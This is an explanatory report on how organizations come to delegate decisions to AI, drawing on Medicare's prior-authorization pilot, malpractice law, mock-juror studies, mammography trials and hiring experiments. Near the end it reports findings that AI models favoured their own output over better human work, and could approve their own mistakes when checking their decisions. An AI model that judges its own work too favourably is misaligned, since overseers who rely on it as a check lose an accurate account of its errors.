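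Officials defend the trial as a way to reduce fraud and contain costs, but doctors and patients interviewed for Tahir's *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026) complained of errors and red tape. Records obtained by EFF support at least the complaints about delay. CMS expected an answer within 72 hours, but one request was pending for 83 days. Two companies issued more than 20,000 denials in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more requests than it approved. High denial rates do not prove that the denials were wrong, since CMS chose these services because it suspected waste. But according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, CMS itself told Virtix that its denial patterns raised questions.

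About a month before the launch, the Ohio contractor, Innovaccer, warned CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. CMS would not postpone the start, so the company said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. If it did so, this was an odd kind of decoupling, because Ohio's AI review formally began on time but did not evaluate the requests. Hanson reports that CMS later threatened to withhold payment because Innovaccer's online portal was still not working.

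The trial was still running in early December 2026. In July the Senate voted 46 to 50, along party lines, against taking up a resolution to repeal it (Olsen, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*, 2026). In June, however, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a bill that would have cut off the trial's funding. That bill stalled, and the temporary spending law that keeps the trial going expires on December 11.

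If Congress or CMS ended the trial, Medicare could take the decisions back fairly easily, because the contractors that used to make them still process the claims. Getting the medical evidence needed to judge the trial is harder. Hanson notes that CMS's letters to the companies do not establish whether patients lost care they needed. Washington state's hospital association, which has an interest in the matter, surveyed 16 hospitals in the state and found that procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved.

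### When a mandate changes who decides

A mandate is most likely to produce real delegation when people can no longer make the decision the old way. In the six states, for example, Medicare will not pay for a listed service unless the claim passes through one of the companies. But a Kentucky judge could comply by looking at the score and then setting the same bail as before, and a Chinese salesperson could comply by sending 200 queries and then doing the job as usual.

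Even when workers are allowed to decide without the AI, doing so may take too long. Suppose a reviewer has eight minutes for each of 60 cases a day and must spend 20 minutes justifying any decision to overrule the software. Each override uses up the time for two and a half other cases, so the reviewer will overrule the software only when it is badly wrong, if at all. An employer could also turn a nominal requirement to use AI into real delegation without issuing a new order. If it dismissed half its support technicians because the AI assistant appeared popular, those who remained might have to act on its answers without time to check them as they used to.

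Decoupling can be unsafe, even though people still make the decisions, by producing misleading evidence. A manager who sees thousands of employees reach their quota may conclude that they have tested the tool and come to rely on it, when many have asked it the same question forty times. Rivals and consultants may then cite the firm as a successful adopter. Decoupling can also protect people from a bad tool, as it may have done in Kentucky, but then nobody has to fix the tool or formally withdraw it.

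When a mandate leads to real delegation, the people who notice the system's errors often cannot stop using it. A doctor in Ohio who thinks the reviews are unreliable can appeal or complain but cannot choose another reviewer, whereas an employer that voluntarily bought a bad screening tool can cancel the contract. If everyone has to use the same system, they will also share its errors. WISeR's use of six separate algorithms reduces that risk, but a lobbyist told Bloomberg Government that the algorithms could produce different decisions for similar patients in different states.

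The most dangerous combination may be real delegation to AI with only nominal human review. Under OPM's test, an official's review can exempt a hiring tool from the testing that would show whether it works, and legal duties of human oversight can also become a formality. In WISeR, clinicians' working hours would help show whether they really reviewed the denials. If they spent 15 minutes on each of the 20,000 denials that two companies issued in three months, the work took about 5,000 hours, or ten people working full time. At one minute each, a single clinician could have signed them all. CMS could ask the companies how many clinicians they employed, how long each review took and how often a clinician overruled the software.

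## How professional standards and fear of liability encourage or restrain delegation

A doctor who uses an AI system has to satisfy her profession and the courts as well as her employer. If they expect competent doctors to consult the system, more doctors will use it. Doctors will delegate decisions to it only if they also come to think that disagreeing with it is risky or pointless. Professional standards and malpractice law can encourage that belief, but they can also make doctors wary of relying on AI.

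### How a practice becomes expected

*When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) uses automated external defibrillators to show how quickly a professional consensus can form. Medical journals published the first articles on their clinical use in the late 1970s. A decade later, studies showed that they helped patients survive, and in 1988 a working group of the American Heart Association endorsed them for first responders. Once a consensus forms, instructors teach the practice, examiners test candidates on it and hospitals write it into their protocols. This is normative pressure in DiMaggio and Powell's sense, though questionnaire scores measure little of it.

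American malpractice law adds a financial penalty. A doctor is liable if she injures a patient by giving worse care than a reasonably competent doctor would have given. Courts usually rely on expert witnesses to establish what such a doctor would have done, and the experts draw on training and guidelines. The profession therefore sets much of the standard that the state enforces, which makes normative and coercive pressure hard to separate.

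Doctors could long defend themselves by showing that they had followed their colleagues' customary practice. This gave them little legal reason to use a new tool until it was common, but a strong reason afterwards, like firms with high thresholds in Granovetter's model. By 2009 almost half the US states had moved to a test of reasonable care, under which a court can find that a whole profession has been too slow to adopt a new tool. Froomkin and colleagues cite research suggesting that the legal test affects practice. In states that switched from custom to a national standard, the adoption of medical innovations moved towards the national average.

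Courts can also enforce a practice that has not been shown to work. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of babies' heartbeats during labour would halve deaths and cases of cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined that prediction, but malpractice verdicts continued, and hospitals came to use the monitors in about 85% of American births. A doctor who has read the later studies may still feel legally safer using the monitor.

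### The argument that malpractice law will make doctors defer

Froomkin and colleagues argue that the law could eventually push doctors to hand diagnosis over to AI. Their argument has six steps:

1. An AI system becomes demonstrably better than doctors, on average, at diagnosing some condition.
2. Courts expect doctors to keep up with better methods.
3. Doctors have few excuses for not using the system, because it can run remotely on scans they already take and needs no expensive machine on site.
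4. Failing to use it therefore becomes negligent, while relying on it counts as competent care.
5. A doctor who overrules it and turns out to be wrong must explain why she rejected the better diagnostician. A doctor who follows it into an error can point to its record.
6. Doctors therefore defer to it, even in cases where their own judgment is better.

There is good precedent for holding people liable for not using a new technology, even when it is not customary in their trade. After a tugboat sailed in 1928 without a working radio and missed the storm warnings, its owners argued that tugs did not customarily carry one. Judge Learned Hand ruled against them because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. American courts now often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it should prevent. If a $20 AI reading prevents one missed diagnosis per thousand readings,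 and each missed diagnosis costs a patient $200,000, the reading avoids $200 of harm on average, so a doctor who skipped it would be hard to defend.

The last two steps matter most for delegation. Suppose an AI diagnoses 950 of 1,000 patients correctly and a doctor working alone diagnoses 900 correctly. Suppose also that their errors are independent and there are only two possible diagnoses. They will disagree on 140 patients, and the doctor will be right on 45 of those. If she overrules the AI only when she is very sure, she might do so 30 times and be right 20 times. Together they would then diagnose 960 patients correctly, more than either would alone.

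But the 20 patients she saved from a wrong diagnosis have no reason to sue, while the 10 she harmed do, and their lawyers can show that the AI had the correct answer. If she stops overruling the AI to avoid such lawsuits, 10 more patients in every thousand will get the wrong diagnosis.

Froomkin and colleagues also worry that if doctors nearly always follow the AI, new medical records will mostly contain its diagnoses, and developers who train the next version on those records may teach it the same mistakes. Demand for specialists would also shrink, leaving fewer people able to notice those mistakes. Delegation would then be unsafe even if the AI were better than doctors at the start. Froomkin and colleagues would prefer to define competent care as AI plus meaningful review by a doctor, but they concede that this would be expensive and that "meaningful" is vague.

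### Why the law might not work this way

Doctors may not have a legal duty to rely on an AI just because it performs better on average. Berz argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that doctors should have to rely on AI only if their institution has endorsed it and they know enough about it to judge when it suits the patient. This rule would protect a doctor who ignored an unfamiliar app, but it would give much less protection to one who ignored a well-documented system her hospital had approved, the situation Froomkin and colleagues have in mind.

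Other legal scholars have made almost the opposite prediction. Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in 2019 that because the law favours standard care, doctors would risk liability by following AI advice that departs from it. All ten physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) were also concerned about over-reliance on AI, which could itself count as negligence. In *It's still 100% on me* (2026), which seems to draw on the same interviews, a physician who had testified in a malpractice case said that following an AI's advice against guidelines carried the same legal risk as following a colleague's. Ten people cannot represent a profession, but their answers suggest that fear of liability currently pushes some doctors towards following guidelines more than towards following AI.

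Another objection, published by Equitable Growth, is that doctors are indispensable because they later establish whether a diagnosis was correct. Equitable Growth expected trouble only once AI began recommending treatments without being able to explain why. The objection holds for false alarms, since a surgeon who operates and finds no tumour knows the diagnosis was wrong, but it is weaker for missed cancers, which may take years to appear.

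Doctors may also defer to AI for reasons unrelated to the law. Digital Health Insights describes a July 2026 study in which doctors judged a treatment for a fictitious disease. They still leaned towards the AI's classification of patients when the results contradicted it, even though no patient could have sued them. The fact that doctors defer to AI therefore doesn't show that malpractice law makes them do it, and changing the law might not stop them.

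### What mock jurors punish

The legal risk of overruling AI depends partly on how jurors react. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in NEJM AI in June 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two hypothetical cases, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain in one case and an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died in the other.

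The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five conditions. One left AI out. In the others, an AI system had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the system made errors. Brown University gives these results for the brain case:

| What jurors learned | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | just over 56% |
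| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors knew how often its all-clears were wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

Disagreeing with a correct AI was clearly worse for the radiologist than having no AI. Making the same mistake as the AI seemed slightly better than having no AI, but each condition had at most about 260 people, so the six-point difference could easily be chance.

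The jurors may have been punishing carelessness rather than disagreement with the software. If software found the bleed, it was probably visible, so it is fair to think that a careful radiologist would have seen it. This inference is weaker if the software raises many false alarms. If it flags 50 healthy scans for every 10 with a bleed, a competent radiologist has to dismiss most of its warnings. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI gets everything right, and found that jurors who knew its error rates were more sympathetic to radiologists.

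It also matters when the radiologist sees the AI's result. In a follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. 74.7% sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result already visible, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it. The 95% interval for the difference is about 11 to 33 percentage points. The patient suffered the same injury in both versions, so a record of independent judgment seems to make disagreeing with the AI much safer for the doctor.

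A second reading takes time, however, which reduces the savings from AI. It might also backfire if a radiologist spots a bleed, then changes her mind because the AI did not flag it. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether reading twice protects radiologists when the AI misses an abnormality.

Two experiments on cancer treatment more directly compared ignoring correct AI advice with following wrong advice. In March 2020, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked American adults about a doctor who had consulted an AI system on a chemotherapy dose (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021). The system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. The patient was harmed in every case, so the advice was wrong if the doctor had followed it and correct if the doctor had rejected it. Tacconelli, Merane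 and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added two German groups (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026).

Participants rated how reasonable the decision was, from 1 to 7. A higher score implies less risk of liability.

| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI overruled | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI overruled |
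|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 (1,356) | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 (1,202) | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians (248) | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German adults (1,358) | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

(The German physicians' 6.07 corrects an obvious misprint, 60.07.)

In every group, a doctor who gave a particular dose scored higher if the AI had recommended it. Among Americans, the AI's agreement raised the score by 1.2 points in 2020, whichever dose the doctor gave, but by only 0.4 in 2023. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the legal incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common, but these figures suggest the opposite. The two samples came from different survey panels, though, so attitudes may not have changed that much.

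The German physicians' views matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. The AI's agreement raised these physicians' ratings by 0.76 points for the unusual dose but by only 0.24 for the standard dose, an increase that could be due to chance. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that doctors have a strong incentive to accept AI advice that matches standard care but keep their discretion when the advice departs from it.

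Mock jurors therefore seem to judge ignoring a correct AI more harshly than following a wrong one. But following the AI is still risky, since half of Bernstein's jurors blamed the radiologist even when the AI had made the same mistake. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a third of 199 mock jurors put some of the blame on the AI. After learning that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, they often moved that blame to its user and the victim.

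The jurors in these experiments all read short descriptions, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts and then deliberate together. Most malpractice claims also settle before trial. The experiments support the fifth step of the malpractice argument, that overruling AI is legally riskier than following it, but they did not test whether this risk changes doctors' decisions.

### Breast screening: trial results and the rule of two readers

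Breast screening may become a case where proof comes before a professional norm. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, but several countries have too few radiologists to keep this up.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women, half to standard double reading and half to an alternative that used AI. In the AI group, a system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI thus decided whether a mammogram got a second reading, but a radiologist still read every one.

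*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading, and had 44% less reading to do. False positives did not rise significantly. The final results, published in the Lancet in January 2026, concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without.

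That is about 82 women compared with 93, a difference that could be chance. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse, and it did. It is less certain whether AI-supported reading is better for patients. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have come to light before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, or some of them may never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, favours the first interpretation because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

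The panel sees AI-supported reading as part of the future of screening, and the trial's researchers say their findings could justify introducing it, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. Formal rules are slower to change. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that many screening programmes, including Germany's, require two independent radiologists. A German clinic that copied the Swedish method would break its programme's rule, even though a large randomized trial supports the method. For now, the rule lets clinics adopt AI but not replace either radiologist with it.

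If guidelines do change, their wording will matter, because "AI-supported screening" covers several degrees of delegation. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* also describes a trial in which AI replaced one of two radiologists and a Korean study in which it assisted a single radiologist. The review advises against combining the three results because the studies asked different questions. A guideline based on MASAI would not justify reading mammograms without a radiologist.

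### Lawyers and the duty to check

The legal profession's guidance puts more weight on the danger of trusting AI. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association's ethics committee concluded that lawyers may use generative AI, but they remain responsible for the work and may not leave tasks that need professional judgment to AI alone. The opinion is advisory, since each state sets its own binding rules, but it interprets duties that lawyers already have, such as competence and honesty towards the court.

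Lawyers' invented citations are also easy to expose. An opposing lawyer can look up a citation in a minute and has an incentive to do so, whereas confirming that an AI read a scan correctly requires another radiologist or a long wait. A radiologist who misses what the AI missed can argue that the abnormality was hard to see, but a lawyer who files an invented case has no such defence.

Under the committee's guidance, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool's summaries against a sample of contracts may not have to reread every contract, so the guidance permits some delegation once there is evidence that the tool works. The committee also thought that lawyers might eventually have to use AI to do some tasks competently. The duty of competence, which now requires them to check AI's output, would then also require them to use AI.

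## Whether delegating decisions to AI has been shown to pay

If organizations delegate decisions to AI because it performs well, there should be evidence that it decides as well as people do, or nearly as well for less money. Experiments show that AI can improve parts of hiring, though in most of them people still made the final choice. The evidence on whole firms is weaker and is more about adopting AI than about delegating decisions to it.

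### Outcomes that nobody observes

An employer can't easily compare a screening tool with its recruiters, because it never sees how rejected applicants would have done. Suppose recruiters hired 100 of 1,000 applicants, and 70 of the 100 stayed a year. The employer then runs the tool on the same applications, and it also picks 100 people. The recruiters had hired 60 of them, of whom 48 stayed. The other 40 never worked there. The share of the tool's picks who would have stayed could therefore be anywhere from 48%, if none of those 40 would have, to 88%, if all of them would have, compared with 70% for the recruiters' picks.

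The tool's figure would be 80% only if the 40 would have done as well as the 60. They might have done worse, because the recruiters rejected them, possibly over something they learned in an interview that was not in the tool's data. Courts have a similar problem, because nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released.

### Bail decisions and hiring tests

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, dealt with this partly by comparing judges, since courts assign cases to them more or less at random. Suppose two judges receive similar defendants, and one releases 90 of every 100 while the other releases 80. An algorithm can pick out the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90, and because all 90 were released, their later behavior is on record. If the remaining 80 committed fewer crimes than the strict judge's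 80, the algorithm was better than the strict judge at choosing whom to jail.

In one simulation, following the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Violent crime also fell, and these gains could be achieved while reducing racial disparities. But they depend on courts following the algorithm's ranking, and many judges in Kentucky ignored the risk scores they were given.

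In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied managers who overruled a hiring test. The test was an online questionnaire that rated applicants green, yellow or red, and 15 firms used it to fill low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. Turnover in these jobs was high, and the median worker left after 99 days. The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times. Workers hired with it stayed just over 25% longer than workers hired without it.

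Managers could still hire whomever they preferred. For each person hired, Hoffman and colleagues counted one exception for every better-rated applicant who was not hired, then divided the total by the largest number possible. Suppose a manager has three green and two yellow applicants for two jobs and hires one of each. Hiring the yellow applicant over the two remaining greens makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made six, so the exception rate is a third. The average rate was 22%.

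The managers who most often overruled the test made hires who left sooner. If they had overruled it because they had useful information the test lacked, they should have made the best hires. Their hires also showed no sign of producing more per hour, although only about a quarter of the workers had productivity data.

The study was observational, and its data did not include job offers, so a manager whose applicants rated green all took jobs elsewhere would look the same as one who had ignored the test. Hoffman and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing managers at the same location and adjusting for local unemployment. Their result suggests that managers overruled the test too often, but not that they should never have overruled it.

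### Interviews by AI

The best recent evidence is a field experiment in the Philippines, reported in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025). PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff for large American and European companies, randomly assigned 40,103 applications to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to one with a human recruiter. Another 13,396 applicants could choose either. The AI followed the recruiters' interview guide. A recruiter then reviewed each interview and the applicant's score on a standardized test, and decided whether to make an offer.

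Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a recruiter. The 95% interval for the difference is about 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points. Applicants assigned to the AI were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month.

These figures cover every applicant in two randomly assigned groups, so the missing outcomes of rejected applicants do not bias the comparison. Starts and month-long stays rose by almost the same percentage, so people who started were about as likely to last a month whether or not AI had interviewed them. This is evidence against the explanation that recruiters were simply more lenient after AI interviews, because the extra hires would then have been worse and more of them should have left.

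A month is a short test, even in a job with high turnover. The paper's latest version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), adds that the hired workers were no less productive. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, describes that result as narrower than the others. The review also warns that an AI interviewer can converse fluently while rewarding a communication style unrelated to the job. That risk is probably smaller in customer service than in most work. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG.

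The company delegated the interview but kept the hiring decision. This arrangement was not clearly cheaper or faster. Jabarian and Henkel estimated that a human interview cost about $2.48 in a low-wage country such as the Philippines, while an AI interview cost between $1.30 and $3.03, plus $10,000 for setup. At $1.30, the savings would cover the setup cost after 8,475 interviews, but at $3.03, each AI interview would cost 55 cents more than a human one. The estimate excludes any extra time recruiters need to review interviews they did not conduct.

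That time may be considerable. Among applicants who applied remotely and later started a job, the median wait between the interview and the offer decision was 6.7 days after an AI interview and 2.6 days after a human one. The whole process took 22 days with AI and 19 without. An employer can speed up hiring by giving recruiters more time for reviews or by letting AI make the decision too. The success of AI interviews could therefore create pressure to delegate a decision that the experiment left with people.

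### Better finalists and lost applicants

*Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a report from an AI interview helps recruiters choose finalists. In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed an AI interview. Among finalists chosen by recruiters who saw the report and the résumé, 46% passed a later human interview, compared with 29% of those chosen by recruiters who saw only the résumé and a score based on it. The hiring manager who conducted these interviews did not know which recruiters had seen the report.

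The estimated gain of 17.5 points has a 95% interval from about 1 to 34, so AI may have helped a great deal or hardly at all. The experiment also did not follow the finalists into work, so it does not show whether those who passed the interview did the job well. Two authors are affiliated with micro1, the platform that runs the AI interviews.

About 75% of the people invited to an AI interview did not complete it. Those who did spent a total of roughly 650 hours on it, assuming 35 minutes per interview, and the employer did not have to pay for that time. In a second experiment, with 34,493 applicants for one junior engineering post, finalists from the AI route had a pass rate 20 percentage points higher, but this difference could be due to chance. If it is real, it may be partly because the applicants who completed the AI interview were more motivated.

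Good applicants may also be among those who leave. Aka and colleagues summarize an experiment with roughly 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs, reported in *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026). Requiring a recorded interview that AI evaluated reduced the number who continued by about 53%, and especially deterred the most qualified applicants and women. An employer that looks only at its finalists could record an improvement without noticing which applicants had dropped out.

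In all these experiments, AI gave people information or an assessment to use. A 2020 study by Bo Cowgill comes closer to real delegation because its algorithm could override people's hiring decisions. According to Aka and colleagues, the algorithm selected candidates better than human reviewers did and gave more interviews to those with unusual backgrounds. There is therefore evidence that AI can choose better than people, but much less than one would expect from the number of studies on AI in hiring.

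### What executives report

An AI tool can improve one decision without making a noticeable difference to the firm. *Firm Data on AI* (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of their firms used AI. Nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

The executives may have missed a real effect. They themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. If everyone at a firm did the same, and AI made those hours 30% more productive, productivity over a 40-hour week would rise by about 1%. A new product or a bad month for sales could easily hide that. Such light use also suggests that most of these firms had delegated few decisions, so the survey provides little evidence on whether delegation pays.

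### What company accounts show

Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, looked at the accounts of 510 large American companies from 2016 to 2025. They used a language model to score each company's AI adoption from 1 (no current use) to 5 (deep integration), based on the passages about AI in its annual reports. By 2025, 11% of the companies had reached a score of 5.

The table gives results for companies outside the technology sector. Each figure is the difference in net profit margin associated with a stage of adoption, compared with no current use, after removing lasting differences between companies.

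| Stage | Difference in margin, in percentage points (95% interval) | Same, with adjustment for each sector's good and bad years |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring AI | −1.7 (−4.8 to +1.4) | −1.6 (−4.7 to +1.5) |
| Pilot phase | −2.7 (−5.2 to −0.2) | −1.7 (−4.4 to +1.0) |
| Used in production | +2.4 (−3.1 to +7.9) | +3.2 (−2.5 to +8.9) |
| Deep integration | +12.6 (+4.4 to +20.8) | +15.0 (+6.2 to +23.8) |

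Yu and colleagues describe this as a J-curve, in which profits dip while a company pays for data systems and reorganization, then rise when the investment matures. After adjusting for sectors' good and bad years, the dip could be due to chance. The rise is based on only 19 companies and is implausibly large, since deep integration would have roughly doubled the whole sample's average margin of 12%. Technology companies with deep integration had margins about 5 percentage points higher, or 2.6 points after the sector adjustment.

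The scoring may have produced some of the gain. To receive the top score, a company had to describe AI as "a core component of the firm's strategy and financial performance". A company whose AI project had failed would be unlikely to write that, so the top group probably contains few expensive failures. Deep integration also had no significant link with revenue per employee, which one would expect to rise if AI saved labour. Yu and colleagues say their estimates are correlations, not effects of AI.

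*The economic impact of artificial intelligence* (Ropele and Tagliabracci, 2026) compared changes in results at Italian firms that adopted AI with changes at firms that did not. The adopters' productivity and profitability rose relative to the other firms', while their total employment did not change detectably. This is better evidence that AI benefited firms than the executives' impressions, but the adopters may have been improving for other reasons, as with factories that sought ISO 9000 certificates. The survey question also listed cloud computing and robotics as examples of AI, so some of the gain may have come from robots.

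None of these studies recorded which decisions the firms had delegated. A company could make money on AI that forecasts demand and lose money on AI that screens job applicants, and its accounts would show only the net result.

### Copying, or investing ahead of returns

One would expect widespread adoption with little measured gain if firms were copying each other, but also if they were in the early years of a worthwhile investment. Suppose a company spends $2 million a year for three years on preparing data and training staff, and then gains $3 million a year. It is $6 million down after three years and breaks even at the end of the fifth. A company that bought the same software only because its rivals had it might also be $6 million down after three years, and an analyst could not tell from the accounts which company was which.

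On average, the executives in *Firm Data on AI* predicted that AI would raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. This forecast is consistent with investing ahead of returns, but executives could also use it to justify a purchase they made to keep up with other firms. It would be more informative to know whether firms set targets in advance and cut spending when they missed them. If most executives again report no effect in three years and still expect one in the following three, the claim that firms are investing ahead of returns will look much weaker.

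*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for the idea that firms are learning. The study, by OpenAI staff and paid contractors, uses records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the company's product for organizations. Among customers that had adopted the product by June 2025, the amount of text it produced rose roughly fourfold by March 2026. This growth suggests that firms found it useful, but quotas and leaderboards can also increase use, as they did at the Chinese device maker and several American technology companies. The publicly traded American adopters were also larger and more valuable than non-adopters, so simply comparing the two groups' profits would mean attributing to AI advantages that adopters already had.

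Companies can also gain from adopting AI because it makes them look legitimate. Yu and colleagues mention Allbirds, a shoe company whose share price rose by more than 600% after it announced it would rebrand as NewBird AI. That gain did not depend on any decision the company's software had made. Such cases are probably rare. When Yu and colleagues compared companies in the same sector and year, investors mostly did not place a higher value on those that had adopted AI more deeply.

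### How rapid improvement changes the evidence

AI has improved so quickly that results from 2025 may understate what it can do now. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often their work was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for the new Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5.

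AI is also getting faster at office tasks such as filling in forms and updating customer records. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

Higher scores do not mean that a model can take over a particular job. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. A freelance client may accept work that Epoch AI would send back. Both tests measure how well AI produces work, and a model that builds a good website may still be poor at choosing whom to hire.

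These gains make it more credible that firms delegating decisions now do so for performance. They cannot explain why a firm delegated in 2023, unless it expected AI to improve and wanted to be ready. Some firms probably did, and they can now replace the poor models in their systems with much better ones. But managers can also excuse any disappointing result by saying that the next model will fix it.

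Rapid improvement in AI makes it harder to tell whether firms adopt it because it performs well or because they are imitating each other. A new model reaches all the firms in an industry at once, so they may adopt it together without any copying. Rapid improvement may also encourage copying, because a firm whose own tests go out of date within months has more reason to rely on what others are doing.

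### Why good average performance does not make delegation safe

A tool can be more accurate than recruiters on average but much less accurate for some applicants. Suppose it is 99% accurate for 95% of applicants but only 60% accurate for the other 5%, who have unusual careers. Its overall accuracy is 97%. Recruiters who are 90% accurate for both groups are less accurate overall, but they make a quarter as many errors about applicants with unusual careers. An employer that knows only the two averages cannot tell whether the tool's errors are tolerable.

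*When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) compared two ways of screening constructed résumés with AI. In one, a model judged each résumé in a single step, and in the other, an agent for the candidate and an agent for the employer exchanged information. The choice of method affected which candidates passed more than how many. Two methods can therefore have similar overall results but select different candidates. The study had no real candidates or job outcomes, so it does not show which method was better.

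As errors become rarer, it also takes more checking to notice when a tool gets worse. Suppose recruiters reread 100 randomly chosen rejections a month. If 20% of the tool's rejections are wrong and an update doubles that to 40%, the recruiters will notice at once. If the rate doubles from 2% to 4%, they should expect to find four errors instead of two, but they would find four or more in about one month in seven even if the tool hadn't changed. At an employer that rejects 50,000 people a month, the increase from 2% to 4% would mean another 1,000 wrongful rejections a month.

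A company may also extend successful delegation until it can no longer check how well the AI performs. PSG could tell how well its AI interviewed because recruiters still interviewed a random group of applicants. If it gave every interview to the AI, it would lose that comparison and, eventually, the recruiters who know how to interview.

Epoch AI found that the models it tested favored their own output over better work by people. This could be a problem if employers also use AI to check its decisions. A model that reviewed its own rejection of an applicant, for example, might approve its own mistake.

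## What works against unsafe delegation, by cause of spread

An employer that suspects its screening tool is unsafe may still face pressure to keep it, and it can do more than obey or refuse. In 1991 the management scholar Christine Oliver described five responses to such pressure, which Winecoff and Watkins (2022), in *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, summarize. Suppose a parent company wants software to choose interview candidates at all its subsidiaries. A subsidiary could:

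- acquiesce and let the software choose;
- compromise by using it for call-centre jobs only;
- avoid the demand by buying the software and letting recruiters ignore it;
- defy the parent openly;
- manipulate the demand, for example by getting its own personnel director onto the committee that writes the policy.

Oliver expected organizations to comply more readily when they see a benefit in conforming, and to resist when they face conflicting demands. A regulator can create such conflicting demands. If the law requires a person to read every rejected application, a subsidiary has a legitimate reason to refuse when its parent company tells it to leave those decisions to AI.

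Organizations can respond to countermeasures in the same five ways. Winecoff and Watkins interviewed 23 people at 20 young AI companies and found a good deal of avoidance. Entrepreneurs sold their products as "AI" to impress investors and clients, though they privately considered the term vague. A company could treat a promise of human review the same way. A countermeasure is therefore more likely to work if it removes the organization's reason for delegating and outsiders can check the result.

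### How firms abandon an entrenched practice

Most research on how practices spread covers only their adoption. *Downsizing and the Deinstitutionalization of Permanent Employment in Japan* (Ahmadjian and Robinson, 2001) is an exception, and follows 1,638 listed companies from 1990 to 1997. Large Japanese firms had an unwritten agreement to employ their regular staff until retirement. When the economy stagnated in the 1990s, many managers decided they had too many people, but a firm that cut jobs risked hostile press coverage and trouble recruiting graduates.

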